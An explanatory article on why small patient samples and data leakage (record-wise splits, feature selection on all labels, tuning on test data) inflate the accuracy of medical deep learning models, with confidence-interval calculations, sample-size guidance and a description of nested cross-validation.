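# Small patient samples and data leakage in medical deep learning: why perfect accuracy is a warning sign

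## How a diagnostic model is trained and tested on patient data

Diagnostic machine learning is used to tell people with a disease from people without it. Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, define machine learning as algorithms that learn patterns from data, and deep learning as the part that uses neural networks with many layers. The data may be voice recordings, brain scans or electroencephalograms (EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp). Many studies with data from a few dozen people report that a deep learning model classifies 95 to 100 percent of cases correctly. Such scores often reflect how researchers tested the model more than how well it would classify new patients. Two common reasons are the small number of people and data leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the model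 or its developers before the test.

A typical example is a March 2025 study of Parkinson's disease, *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, by Bera, Geem and colleagues. They took EEG recordings of 28 people from the University of Iowa, 14 with the disease and 14 without, cut the first two minutes of each recording into 120 one-second pieces, and trained a deep network to label each piece. In testing, the network labelled 99.29 percent of the pieces correctly. The figure doesn't show how accurately it would diagnose new patients, because the test was "subject dependent", meaning that the network had already trained on other seconds from the same 28 people. When the researchers repeated the experiment on people the network had not trained on, its average accuracy was between 61 and 64 percent, and it consistently failed on one of the two groups.

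### Fitting a classifier

The subjects of a study are the people in it, both patients and healthy controls. A record is one item given to the model, such as a second of EEG, a voice clip or one slice of a brain scan. Bera and colleagues had 28 subjects and 3,360 one-second EEG records from Iowa.

To train a model, researchers first turn each record into a list of numbers. They usually compute features from the raw signal, such as the highest heart rate in some interval, and pair each list of features with a label such as "healthy" (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017, *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*). Bera and colleagues computed the signal strength in five frequency bands at each of 29 electrodes, which gave 145 numbers per second of EEG. The network combines these numbers in successive layers and outputs a score *p* between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for Parkinson's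 disease.

A loss function then measures how wrong the score is. The study uses binary cross-entropy, which equals −log *p* for a patient's record and −log(1 − *p*) for a control's, where *p* is the score. A patient's record with a score of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one with a score of 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. After each batch of records, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, repeating this over many passes through the data. Nothing in this procedure is specific to Parkinson's disease, so learning any pattern that correlates with the labels lowers the loss, whether the pattern comes from the disease or from something else about these particular people.

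Deep networks need many examples because they have many weights and must learn the useful patterns from the data instead of getting them from a researcher. Aggul (2026), in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, compared four networks with 1,730 to 227,667 weights. The larger of the study's two groups had 149 people. With so many weights and so few people, many different settings will fit the training data, and there is little basis in the data for choosing the ones that would also work on new people.

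Patients' recordings are expensive and hard to obtain, so researchers make more examples by cutting several minutes of EEG into segments of a few seconds, or a three-dimensional scan into flat slices (Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues, 2024, *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*). Cutting also gives the records the form that common network designs require. Each piece gets the label of the person it came from. This greatly increases the number of records without adding people, and pieces of one recording resemble each other closely. Rahman (2026), in *Learning Under Extreme Data Scarcity*, cut the brain scans of 40 people into several thousand slices and still puts the effective sample size at 40.

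### Measuring how well it works

A high score on the data used to train a model is little evidence that it will work on new patients, so researchers split their data into three sets. They fit the model on the training data and use the validation data to choose its settings, such as the number of passes through the training data. They should use the test data only to measure the finished model's performance.

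Three separate portions are a luxury when there are only a few dozen people. The usual substitute is cross-validation, which Wilimitis and Walsh (2023), in *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, recommend for small medical data sets because it puts all of the data to use. Researchers divide the data into some number of parts, or folds, often five or ten. They train on all folds but one, test on the one they left out, and repeat this until every fold has served once as the test; then they average the results. Bera and colleagues used five folds. (In nested cross-validation, a second cross-validation inside the training data makes every choice of features and settings.)

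An invented example illustrates the common measures of performance. Suppose a model gives each of ten test subjects one score, and a score above 0.5 counts as a diagnosis.

| | Scores | Diagnosed as patients | Declared healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five patients | 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60, 0.35 | 4 | 1 |
| Five controls | 0.65, 0.55, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 2 | 3 |

Accuracy is the share of all subjects that the model classifies correctly, here 7 of 10, or 70 percent. Sensitivity is the share of patients it detects, 4 of 5, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of controls it correctly classifies as healthy, 3 of 5, or 60 percent.

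Accuracy misleads when one group is much larger than the other. Aggul's Parkinson's data came from 100 patients and 49 controls, so a program that labeled everyone a patient would be 67 percent accurate but have a specificity of zero. Aggul therefore relied mainly on balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which would be 50 percent for such a program.

All of these measures also depend on the threshold. In the example, raising it from 0.5 to 0.67 would correctly classify the two wrongly diagnosed controls but miss one more patient, so accuracy would rise to 80 percent without any change to the model. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a single threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The five patients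 and five controls make 25 pairs, and the patient has the higher score in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 0.88.

Researchers can compute any of these figures over records or over people. The 99.29 percent that Bera and colleagues report is the share of seconds classified correctly, with about 24 of the 3,360 wrong. A doctor needs one result per person, so researchers average the scores of all of a person's records or take a vote among them.

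### Overfitting and data leakage

A model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training data that do not recur in new subjects. If a few of the patients in a study clenched their jaws during the recording, a network might learn to treat the electrical traces of jaw muscles as a sign of Parkinson's disease. Testing the model on patients whose data was not used in training exposes the problem, because the model does well on the training data and badly on the test data.

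Data leakage makes the test unreliable. The training and test scores are then both high, so comparing them no longer reveals an overfitted model. Even a patient's ID number can leak the diagnosis. Brookshire and colleagues describe a data-mining competition on breast cancer in which ID numbers predicted who had the disease, possibly because the organisers had merged data from several institutions. A model could score well on the competition's test by using these numbers, but it would be useless in a hospital that numbers its patients differently.

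Bera and colleagues checked for overfitting by plotting accuracy on the training and validation data over successive passes. The two curves stayed close together, so they concluded that the network was not overfitting to any significant degree. But these curves came from the subject-dependent experiment, where the training and validation records came from the same 28 people, so a network that had merely memorised those people would have produced similar curves. Rahman obtained similar curves after mixing slices from the same people across the training and validation data, but concluded that the absence of a gap on a hard medical task with few subjects is a strong sign that the test is flawed. Rahman's interpretation seems right here, given how far the accuracy of Bera and colleagues' network fell on new people.

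A smaller network or a larger group of subjects reduces overfitting, but to deal with leakage, researchers have to divide the data again and repeat the test.

### Two ways of dividing the records

In an example with three subjects, Anna and Carl have Parkinson's disease and Ben does not. Each contributes three records: A1 to A3 from Anna, B1 to B3 from Ben, and C1 to C3 from Carl. Researchers have two ways to set aside a third of the nine records for testing.

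- In a record-wise split they shuffle the records without regard to whose they are. The training data might be A1, A3, B1, B2, C2 and C3, and the test data A2, B3 and C1.
- In a subject-wise split they divide the people, and all of a person's records go along. The training data might be everything from Anna and Ben, and the test data everything from Carl.

After the record-wise split, the training data include two other records from the same patient as each test record, labeled with the correct diagnosis. The network can label C1 just by matching it to C2 and C3. This is subject-level leakage, in which records from one subject are in both the training and the test data. After the subject-wise split, the training data include none of Carl's records. The network has to find something in his records that he shares with Anna and not with Ben. This is much harder, and it is also the task the network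 would face with a new patient.

Three people are too few for a real study. When Ben is the test subject, the training data contain no healthy person. Researchers with more subjects can guard against this by stratifying, which means giving every fold about the same proportion of patients to healthy people.

The UK government's regulatory guidance, *Good machine learning practice for medical device development guiding principles*, states that training and test data should be independent of one another. It lists the patient, how the data were acquired and the site among the possible sources of dependence.

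### The split has to match the use

As a general rule, Saeb and colleagues say that the test data should relate to the training data in the same way as the data on which the model will be used. Researchers should therefore use a subject-wise split to test a model that will diagnose new people. If doctors will use the model in other hospitals, researchers should hold out whole hospitals for testing.

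Some models follow one known person over time. *Personalizing Seizure Detection for Individual Patients by Optimal Selection of EEG Signals* describes a detector trained on EEG from a patient's own hospital stay, including at least one seizure. The same patient then wears a small device with two EEG channels at home. Because the detector is meant for that patient, the training data should include them. Gaël Varoquaux argues in Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, that the proper test for such a model is to train it on the person's earlier records and have it classify later ones. *A Cascaded Quantized Spiking Neural Network for Real-Time ECG Arrhythmia Detection* defends testing a wearable heart monitor on its own user along these lines, and treats performance on unseen patients as a separate question.

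A good score on that kind of test is useful, but it doesn't show how well the model works on patients it wasn't trained on. Brookshire and colleagues point out that seizure detectors built this way also first need a large set of labelled recordings from each new patient.

Papers do not fully agree on which split suits which use. Wilimitis and Walsh suggest that a record-wise split may suit diagnosis at a single clinical encounter and a subject-wise split prognosis over time, nearly the reverse of the pairing in Saeb and colleagues. The choice depends on whether the model, once in use, will already have labelled records of the person it is assessing, which the words "diagnosis" and "prognosis" probably obscure. For a first diagnosis it will not, because a label for that person would be the diagnosis. Bera and colleagues present their network as a possible tool for early diagnosis, so the relevant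 result is the 61 to 64 percent.

Test scores can be too high for several reasons. With few subjects, a very good result can be luck, and small studies are common. *Applications of machine learning for computer-aided diagnosis of Parkinson's disease* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten EEG studies of the disease, six of which had fewer than 50 participants. Researchers can also let the test data influence their choices, for example by picking features using every subject's diagnosis before they divide the data. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (Datta and Miranda Soberanis, 2026) examines this practice. A model can recognise individuals whose diagnosis was in its training data, which is known as identity confounding. Finally, the recordings of patients and controls can differ for reasons other than the disease. In the voice study *A Pilot Study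 of VGGish-CNN as a Model for the Classification* (Rashidi, Shah and colleagues, 2026), only the people with Parkinson's disease had a first session in hospital, with a studio microphone and a vocal booth. Splitting the data by subject would not remove that difference.

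## What a perfect score on a few subjects can and cannot show

Suppose a study has avoided every form of leakage. The researchers split the data by subject, finished the model before they opened the test data, and gave each test subject a single diagnosis. The model diagnosed all 20 test subjects correctly. It might still misdiagnose one new person in six, because a test on 20 people is too small to reliably distinguish such a model from a flawless one.

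### The lower limit for a perfect score

Let *p* be the model's true accuracy, the share of all future subjects it would diagnose correctly. If the *n* test subjects are a random sample of those future subjects, the model diagnoses each one correctly with probability *p* and all of them correctly with probability *p*^*n*. A model with a true accuracy of 90 percent has a 12 percent chance of a perfect score on 20 subjects (0.9^20 = 0.12) and a 43 percent chance on eight.

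A confidence interval reverses this calculation. It contains every value of *p* under which the observed result would not be too surprising. A two-sided 95 percent interval allows a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end, so its lower limit is the accuracy at which a perfect score would have a probability of exactly 2.5 percent:

*p*^*n* = 0.025, and therefore *p* = 0.025^(1/*n*)

The upper limit is 100 percent, since a perfect score is consistent with a perfect model. The more familiar interval, the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is useless here. Its standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which is zero when the observed accuracy *p* is 100 percent, so the interval has no width.

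Readers who only want to know how bad the model could be can use a one-sided limit, with 0.05 in place of 0.025. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this limit is close to 1 − 3/*n* for larger *n*. After *n* cases without an error, the true error rate could therefore still be about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Subjects, all diagnosed correctly | Lower limit, two-sided | Lower limit, one-sided | Rule of three |
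|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 47% | 25% |
| 8 | 63% | 69% | 62.5% |
| 20 | 83% | 86% | 85% |
| 40 | 91% | 93% | 92.5% |
| 100 | 96% | 97% | 97% |

The shortcut is inaccurate for fewer than about 20 subjects, but it errs on the side of caution. Real test sets can be as small as the one in the first row. Rahman divided 40 people by subject, putting 32 in the training data, four in the validation data and four in the test data. Four correct diagnoses out of four would not rule out a true accuracy below 50%.

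Solving the same equation for *n* gives the number of people a study needs. A lower limit above 95 percent requires at least 72 test subjects, all classified correctly, and a lower limit above 99 percent requires at least 368. A study of a few dozen people therefore cannot establish an accuracy of 99 percent, however well it is run.

The limits for sensitivity and specificity are lower still, because each is measured on only part of the group. If the 20 subjects are ten patients and ten controls, a perfect score gives a lower limit of 69 percent for each. Only eight of the 32 people in the Parkinson's voice dataset that Datta and Miranda Soberanis analysed are healthy. A model that correctly classified all eight as healthy could still have a specificity of 63 percent and misdiagnose more than a third of healthy people.

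A perfect score on 20 subjects shows that the model isn't guessing, provided the test had no data leakage. Coin flips would get all 20 diagnoses right about once in a million attempts. The score is strong evidence that the model detects some difference between these patients and these controls, though the difference may not be the disease. The score is weak evidence of how often the model will be wrong.

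### Recordings and people

The formula is valid only if the *n* results are independent, and several recordings of one person are not. The voice dataset has 195 recordings from 32 people. If a model classified every recording correctly, *n* = 195 would give a lower limit of 98 percent on its accuracy. With *n* = 32 the lower limit is 89 percent, so the upper limit on the error rate is nearly six times as high.

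Counting only people can be too strict, since a second recording of someone does add a little information. The effective sample size expresses how much. For *n* subjects with *m* records each, it is

*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is the correlation between the results of two records from the same person. The denominator is the factor by which this correlation increases the variance of an average. If *r* is 0, the records are as good as new people and the effective sample size is *nm*. If *r* is 1, a person's records are all right or all wrong together and it is *n*, which is how Rahman counted.

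The EEG study by Bera and colleagues has 28 people with 120 records each. If *r* is 0.5, the effective sample size is 3,360 / (1 + 119 × 0.5), or about 56. Recording each person for an hour instead of two minutes would hardly help, because as *m* grows the effective sample size approaches *n*/*r*, which is also 56.

Researchers can usually estimate *r* from how a model's errors cluster in certain people. A perfect score has no errors, so the test results contain no information about *r*. It is safest to set *r* to 1 and use the number of people as the sample size.

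Max Little, in Little and colleagues, disputes that recordings of one person depend on each other much. In a clinical dataset he examined, the average correlation between successive recordings of the same person was only 0.06. But this serial correlation describes whether one recording predicts how the next will deviate from that person's own average, while *r* also includes the average that all the person's recordings share. In the same dataset, each subject's distribution of the feature Little examined was significantly different from that of the rest. When people differ this much, a model is likely to be right about most of a person's recordings or wrong about most of them, so *r* can be high while the serial correlation is close to zero.

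### Why the spread across folds is too small

With so few people, most researchers use cross-validation and report the average score with an error bar based on how much the folds differ. The usual formula for the variance of an average of *J* scores is *S*²/*J*, where *S*² is the variance of the scores. This formula holds only if the scores are independent.

Scores from different folds are not independent. In five-fold cross-validation, any two models share three quarters of their training subjects, and each model's test data are training data for the other four. An unusual group of subjects therefore affects all the scores, and the differences between folds don't reveal it.

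Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed a correction in 2003. If every pair of scores has the correlation ρ, the variance of their average is *S*² × (1/*J* + ρ/(1 − ρ)). Nobody can estimate ρ reliably from a single round of cross-validation, so Nadeau and Bengio set it to the share of the data used for testing. This gives

corrected variance = (1/*J* + *n*_test/*n*_train) × *S*²

Suppose researchers with 40 subjects repeat five-fold cross-validation ten times, reshuffling the people each time. This gives 50 scores, each from a model trained on 32 people and tested on eight. If the scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.4 points, while the corrected formula gives 5.2. More repetitions shrink the corrected formula's first term toward zero but leave the second unchanged, which is right because reshuffling the same 40 people adds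 no new subjects. Datta and Miranda Soberanis used this correction when they compared ways of testing Parkinson's models, and they rejected standard tests that treat the scores of overlapping folds as independent.

Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured the size of the problem using artificial data, so that the true accuracy would be available for comparison. Varoquaux generated two overlapping groups of cases and used cross-validation to estimate how well a support vector machine (a classifier that places a flat boundary between two groups) could separate them. The same kind of classifier was then tested on 10,000 new cases and was about 75 percent accurate. Repeating this 1,000 times for each sample size allowed the error bars that researchers would have computed to be compared with the actual errors of cross-validation. The table gives both for 50 random splits, each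 with a fifth of the data held out.

| Cases in the study | Error bar computed from the splits | Actual margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±3.4 points | ±15.3 points |
| 100 | ±2.0 points | ±8.1 points |
| 300 | ±1.1 points | ±4.1 points |
| 1,000 | ±0.6 points | ±2.1 points |

With the 50 splits, the computed error bars were on average 0.26 times as wide as they should have been. With leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each case is its own fold, the factor was 0.73. The Nadeau-Bengio formula predicts almost the same factors, 0.27 and 0.71, so in this experiment it would have corrected the error bars to nearly the right width.

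As a rough guide, Varoquaux suggests margins of ±15 percentage points for 30 cases, ±10 for 100, ±6 for 300 and ±3 for 1,000. One score in 20 will be too high by more than the margin, and one in 20 too low. These margins assume a true accuracy of about 75 percent and shrink as accuracy approaches 100 percent. They can also be too narrow when the data include several records per person. Most of the error came from the small number of test cases. The errors stayed about the same size when Varoquaux replaced the trained classifier with the best possible rule for the artificial data, which needed no training.

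A similar spread appeared in a public competition to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans, which had two test sets of 30 and 28 people. The same entry's accuracy often differed by around 15 points between the two. *Validating the Validation* (2019), a reanalysis of models that predict the biological activity of chemical compounds, repeated the simulations with AUROC instead of accuracy and again found error bars that were too narrow.

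The correction doesn't help with a perfect score, however, because if every fold scores 100 percent, *S*² is zero, and so is any multiple of it. For 40 subjects, the lower limit is still no better than 91 percent, even though "100 ± 0 percent" over ten folds seems to leave no uncertainty.

### Small samples from a large study

Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, examined how sample size affects measured accuracy, using real brain scans from 1,868 people, half of them with major depression. A support vector machine trained and tested on this large dataset was 61 percent accurate. Other methods had done little better in an earlier competition with scans from the same source, where 49 teams reached between 60 and 65 percent. Smaller studies had often reported 80 percent or more.

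The researchers then imitated those smaller studies. For every sample size from 4 to 150, they drew 1,000 random samples, each with as many patients as controls, and ran leave-one-out cross-validation on each. In a second experiment, they kept only the training data small and tested each model on 300 people. In a third, they trained one model on 1,254 people and kept only the test data small. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy, with the standard deviation in brackets.

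| What was small | 20 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| The whole study | 10–95% (15) | 35–81% (6) |
| Only the training data | 32–69% (7) | 51–70% (3) |
| Only the test data | 35–95% (10) | 51–79% (4) |

With a lucky draw of 20 people, a nearly useless classifier reached 95 percent accuracy. The third row shows that this can happen without any change to the model. With a small training set and a large test set, accuracy never rose above 70 percent. The researchers found a similar pattern with 48 other combinations of methods, and with a dummy classifier that guessed without using the scans, so the spread in accuracy isn't specific to depression or brain images.

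Among samples of 20 people, 13 percent gave an accuracy of 70 percent or more. Other samples, by chance, gave equally misleading low scores. Researchers are less likely to publish low scores, which may be one reason published accuracy tends to fall as studies get larger.

A model with a true accuracy of 61 percent would diagnose 20 out of 20 people correctly in about one of every 20,000 tests, and eight out of eight in about one of every 50. So when a small study reports a perfect score on a problem where large studies find 61 percent accuracy, chance is a plausible explanation only if the test set was tiny. Otherwise, a flaw in the test is more likely.

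*Impact of Dataset Size on 3D CNN Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Classification* (2025) trained deep learning networks to detect bleeding inside the skull, using 20 to 50 scans that showed it and 20 to 150 that did not. Like Flint and colleagues, who did not use deep learning, it found unstable results with the smallest datasets. Some networks trained on very few cases had deceptively high accuracy or AUROC. For two of the types of bleeding, an AUROC above 0.6 required at least 100 normal scans and 20 with bleeding.

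### Why a perfect training score is uninformative

All these limits apply to scores on test data. A perfect score on training data is much weaker evidence, because a flexible enough model will reach it whether or not the data contain a real pattern.

This is easiest to see with a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and diagnoses the disease if the total is above zero. It fits the training data perfectly if the weights and constant make the total +1 for every patient and −1 for every control. This gives one equation per person, with one unknown per feature plus one for the constant. When there are at least as many unknowns as people, the equations have a solution however the people are labelled, except in special cases such as two people with identical features. In the study by Flint and colleagues, each scan had 58,255 features, so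 a linear classifier could have separated any 20 of the subjects perfectly into any two groups, such as people born on odd and even days.

Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 what happens when there are fewer features. For *N* people and a classifier with *d* weights, including the constant, the number of ways of labelling the people that a linear classifier can separate is

2 × [C(*N* − 1, 0) + C(*N* − 1, 1) + … + C(*N* − 1, *d* − 1)]

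where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*. There are 2^*N* possible labellings in all. For 40 people, 39 features are enough to separate every one of them, and 19 features are enough for exactly half. With ten features the share falls below one in 500, so a perfect fit would then be hard to explain by chance. Medical studies are rarely in that position. If Bera and colleagues had averaged their 145 features to get one set per person, a linear classifier could have fitted their 28 subjects under any assignment of diagnoses.

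Deep networks can memorise far more labels than the few dozen diagnoses in a small patient study. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues took 50,000 small photographs in ten categories and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Standard image networks still learned the assigned label for every training photograph. They could only have done so by memorising the photographs, and they did no better than guessing on new ones.

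A result is evidence for a claim only if it would be less likely if the claim were false. A network that would reach 100 percent on the training data with diagnoses assigned by coin toss will also reach it with real ones, so a perfect training score isn't evidence that the network has found a real sign of disease. The network may still be useful, because many networks that fit their training data perfectly also work well on new cases.

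### How many subjects are enough

Most AI studies in healthcare don't explain how they chose their sample size, and their datasets are often too small to train or test a clinical model, according to Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2025) in *Importance of sample size on the quality and utility of AI-based prediction*. Researchers need to choose two separate sample sizes, one for developing a good model and one for finding out how good it is.

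An old rule of thumb for developing a prediction model is to have at least ten "events" per predictor, where an event is usually a patient with the disease. By that rule, a regression on the 145 features of Bera and colleagues would need 1,450 patients, and they had 14. The rule is crude. Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, report that some researchers found five events per predictor adequate when the predictors were only weakly correlated and the method kept the weights small, while others recommend 20 for a good estimate of AUROC. *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* (2020) also says that the right number depends on the context.

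The newer approach is to simulate the study in advance. Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, describe a procedure that works with any type of model. Researchers first specify a plausible "true" relation between the predictors and the disease and use it to create a large artificial population. They then draw a sample of the planned size, train a model on it and measure its performance in the whole population. Repeating these last steps about 1,000 times shows how well the models perform on average and how much their performance varies.

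The worked example is a model with nine predictors for complications of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. The assumed true model has an AUROC of 0.76. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the predictors into a probability, averaged 0.68 when trained on 75 women and 0.75 when trained on 456, the minimum sample size under an earlier formula. Gradient boosting, a more flexible method that combines many decision trees, averaged only 0.64 and 0.67 at those sample sizes. The comparison somewhat favors logistic regression, because a logistic regression model generated the artificial outcomes.

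Even 456 women were too few for reliable probabilities. A model is well calibrated if about 70 of every 100 patients it gives a 70 percent risk have the complication. By the criterion that Riley and colleagues chose, a 90 percent chance of a well-calibrated model required about 1,000 women, even with a form of regression designed to limit overfitting.

Shamsutdinova and colleagues likewise distinguish a sample size that is sufficient on average from one that gives, say, an 80 percent chance of a good enough model. The difference matters especially for deep networks, which can change a great deal with small changes in the training data and so need more of it. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* (2025) notes that most methods other than regression need larger datasets and that their requirements are harder to calculate. In March 2026, *Sample size calculation for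 training ensemble machine learning models on health data* stated that there was still no established method for machine learning. The simulation procedure fills part of this gap, but it requires a plausible model of how the predictors relate to the disease, which few researchers could write down for raw EEG or brain scans.

Another option is a learning curve, which plots performance against the number of training subjects. In *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data*, Silvey and Liu (2024) computed such curves for four methods on 16 datasets, each with at least 70,000 cases. CHEO Research's *How much data is enough?* describes a calculator based on similar work on 13 large health datasets. Researchers with only a few dozen subjects can't see where their own curve levels off, and Shamsutdinova and colleagues found that extrapolating from small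 pilot samples has had mixed success.

The size of a test set is easier to plan. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* (2026) points out that the complexity of a finished model doesn't affect how much test data it needs, because the model is no longer learning from the data. A deep network therefore needs the same number of test subjects as a simple checklist. A larger training set also doesn't make a separate test more precise.

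Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, suggest at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without it as a starting point, but recommend calculating the sample size needed for the specific model. They calculated that a model predicting which hospital patients with covid-19 will get worse would need 347 people to estimate the AUROC to within about 0.05, and 949 to check calibration properly. They also cite a model that predicts pain from brain imaging and other measurements, which its developers had tested on 53 people. It explained 40 percent of the variation in pain, with a confidence interval from 20 to 60 percent, and narrowing that interval to ten points would take 886 people. If a diagnostic model classified 100 patients and 100 controls correctly, the confidence intervals for its sensitivity and specificity would both have a lower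 limit of 96 percent.

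## Choosing features and settings with the test subjects in view

The confidence interval for a test score assumes that the researchers tested one finished model. If they tested many and reported the best, the score is too high, even when no subject is in both the training and the test data.

Models that only flip coins show how large this effect can be. One such model has about a 2 percent chance of diagnosing at least 15 of 20 people correctly, an accuracy of 75 percent or more. If researchers try 100 of them independently, the chance that at least one does this well is about 88 percent. The table gives the average accuracy of the best coin-flipping model.

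| Models tried | 20 test subjects | 200 test subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 67% | 55% |
| 100 | 77% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 61% |

Real models tested on the same people make many of the same mistakes, so 100 of them amount to fewer than 100 independent tries. But real models often have some ability, and luck adds to it. Flint and colleagues' depression classifier was 61 percent accurate on a large dataset. Among 100 independent models of that quality, the chance that at least one gets 18 or more of 20 people right is 37 percent, and the chance that at least one gets all 20 right is about 1 in 200. Reaching 100 percent by luck usually takes a much larger search, which feature selection can provide.

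### Selecting features with everyone's labels

Brain scans and gene tests produce thousands of features per person, so researchers often keep only those that differ most between patients and controls. If they select these features using the whole dataset and cross-validate afterwards, data from the people in each test fold have already influenced which features the model uses.

Suppose a blood test measures gene activity with 22,277 probes in 40 patients and 19 controls, and no probe has anything to do with the disease. Each probe's average level will still differ slightly between the groups by chance. With so many probes, the 50 largest differences will each be about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Because these differences exist in the whole group of 59, they also exist, on average, in whichever people the researchers hold out. If the probes were independent of each other, a classifier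 that added up all 50 would separate patients from controls almost perfectly in every test fold, but would do no better than guessing in new people.

Datta and Miranda Soberanis ran this experiment on a real Parkinson's dataset of the same size. Each person gave one blood sample, so subject-level leakage was impossible. The researchers ranked the probes by the size of the difference between patients and controls, relative to its standard error, and kept the top 50 or 1,000. They did the ranking either once, on all 59 people, or separately inside each training fold, and kept everything else the same. They used an elastic net, a regression that keeps weights small and sets many to zero, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

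| Probes kept | Model | AUROC, probes ranked on everyone | AUROC, probes ranked in training folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Elastic net | 0.998 | 0.711 |
| 50 | Random forest | 0.963 | 0.747 |
| 1,000 | Elastic net | 0.997 | 0.797 |
| 1,000 | Random forest | 0.932 | 0.753 |

The size of the inflation is uncertain because the study had so few people. For the elastic net with 50 probes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.10 to 0.48. Even the 0.711 may be partly due to how the study recruited its patients and controls.

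The mistake was to use the test subjects' labels when selecting probes. Selecting probes with labels was acceptable in itself, and without it the elastic net did no better than guessing.

The researchers also tried selecting the probes with the highest variance, those whose levels varied most from person to person, whatever the diagnosis. This time, it made little difference whether they used everyone's data or only the training folds. With 50 probes, the elastic net's AUROC was 0.502 one way and 0.518 the other. Variance is calculated without the labels, so shuffling the 59 diagnoses wouldn't change which probes were selected. The selection therefore can't favour probes that happen to match the test subjects' diagnoses.

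This argument is stronger than the experiment. Datta and Miranda Soberanis made the comparison only with the elastic net. When they fitted it to 1,000 high-variance probes, it set every weight to zero, so it would score 0.5 with or without leakage.

The problem has been known since the early years of gene-expression research. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, examined other researchers' claims that a few genes were enough to classify tissue samples almost without error. Those researchers had selected the genes using the same samples on which they later tested the classifier. When Ambroise and McLachlan repeated the gene selection in every round of cross-validation on two published datasets, the error was no longer zero.

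### Tuning, stopping and picking a winner

Most methods have settings that researchers must choose, such as how strongly to penalise large weights. Researchers usually run cross-validation with each combination of settings and keep the one with the best average score. This is a reasonable way to choose settings, but the best average is not a fair estimate of accuracy. With seven values for each of two settings, for example, it is the highest of 49 scores on the same people.

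Researchers training a deep network also have to choose when to stop. Suppose that after every pass through the training data, a network classifies the same 12 of 20 test subjects correctly and the same four wrongly. The other four have scores close to the threshold, and the network gets each of them right half the time, so its accuracy averages 70 percent. The chance that it gets all four right after a given pass is one in 16, but the chance that it does so at least once in 50 independent passes is 96 percent. A researcher who stops at the best test score would then report 80 percent. Successive passes are not really independent, so the chance is lower in practice, but the best test score is still biased upward. Stopping at the best validation score keeps the test data out of the choice, but that score is also biased upward, so researchers shouldn't report it as the result.

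When researchers compare ten network designs on one test set and report only the winner, they are reporting the highest of ten scores. Even a single design can produce many scores, because training depends on a number called the random seed. The seed sets the network's starting weights and usually the order of the training records, so each seed gives a slightly different network. It may also determine which subjects are in the test data. Flint and colleagues found that with only 20 test subjects, this alone can change the score greatly.

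Readers can rarely detect this kind of selection, because a paper may describe only the winning design and seed. Researchers can also do it without realizing it. Someone who trains a single network on a public dataset may have chosen the design because it did well on the same subjects in earlier papers.

A competition with secret test labels prevents most of these problems, though the winning score may still be partly luck because it is the best of many. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* (2026) describes a blind competition to recognise autism, mainly from brain scans. The best entries had an AUROC of about 0.80 on the secret test data but 0.72 on people from another site, whom the organisers added after the competition closed. Some of the drop may be because the best entries were lucky on the first test, and some is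 probably due to the new site.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation lets researchers make all these choices and still test the model on people whose data played no part in them. With ten outer folds, it works as follows.

1. Divide the subjects into ten outer folds and set one aside as the test fold.
2. Divide the subjects in the other nine into inner folds.
3. For each combination of settings, run cross-validation on the inner folds. Each time, select the features and fit the model on the inner training data only, then score the model on the inner fold left out.
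4. Take the combination with the best average score. Use it to select features and fit a new model on all nine outer training folds.
5. Test this model once on the outer test fold.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with each of the other outer folds as the test fold, starting from scratch each time, and average the ten test scores.

The inner scores are only for choosing the settings. The average in step 6 is the result to report. If subjects have several records each, both divisions have to keep each subject's records together.

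Wilimitis and Walsh include selecting features, methods and settings in the cross-validation loop. They also include filling in missing values and putting features on a common scale, because the averages used for these two steps would otherwise include the test subjects. Basic cleaning, such as converting data types, can be done before the loop.

The main drawback of nested cross-validation is computing time. With ten outer folds, ten inner folds and 49 combinations of settings, researchers have to fit 4,910 models, compared with 490 for ordinary cross-validation. If each model takes an hour to train, that is almost seven months on one machine. Wilimitis and Walsh compared the two methods on records of 41,121 hospital visits and found that nesting reduced the optimistic bias but was harder to compute.

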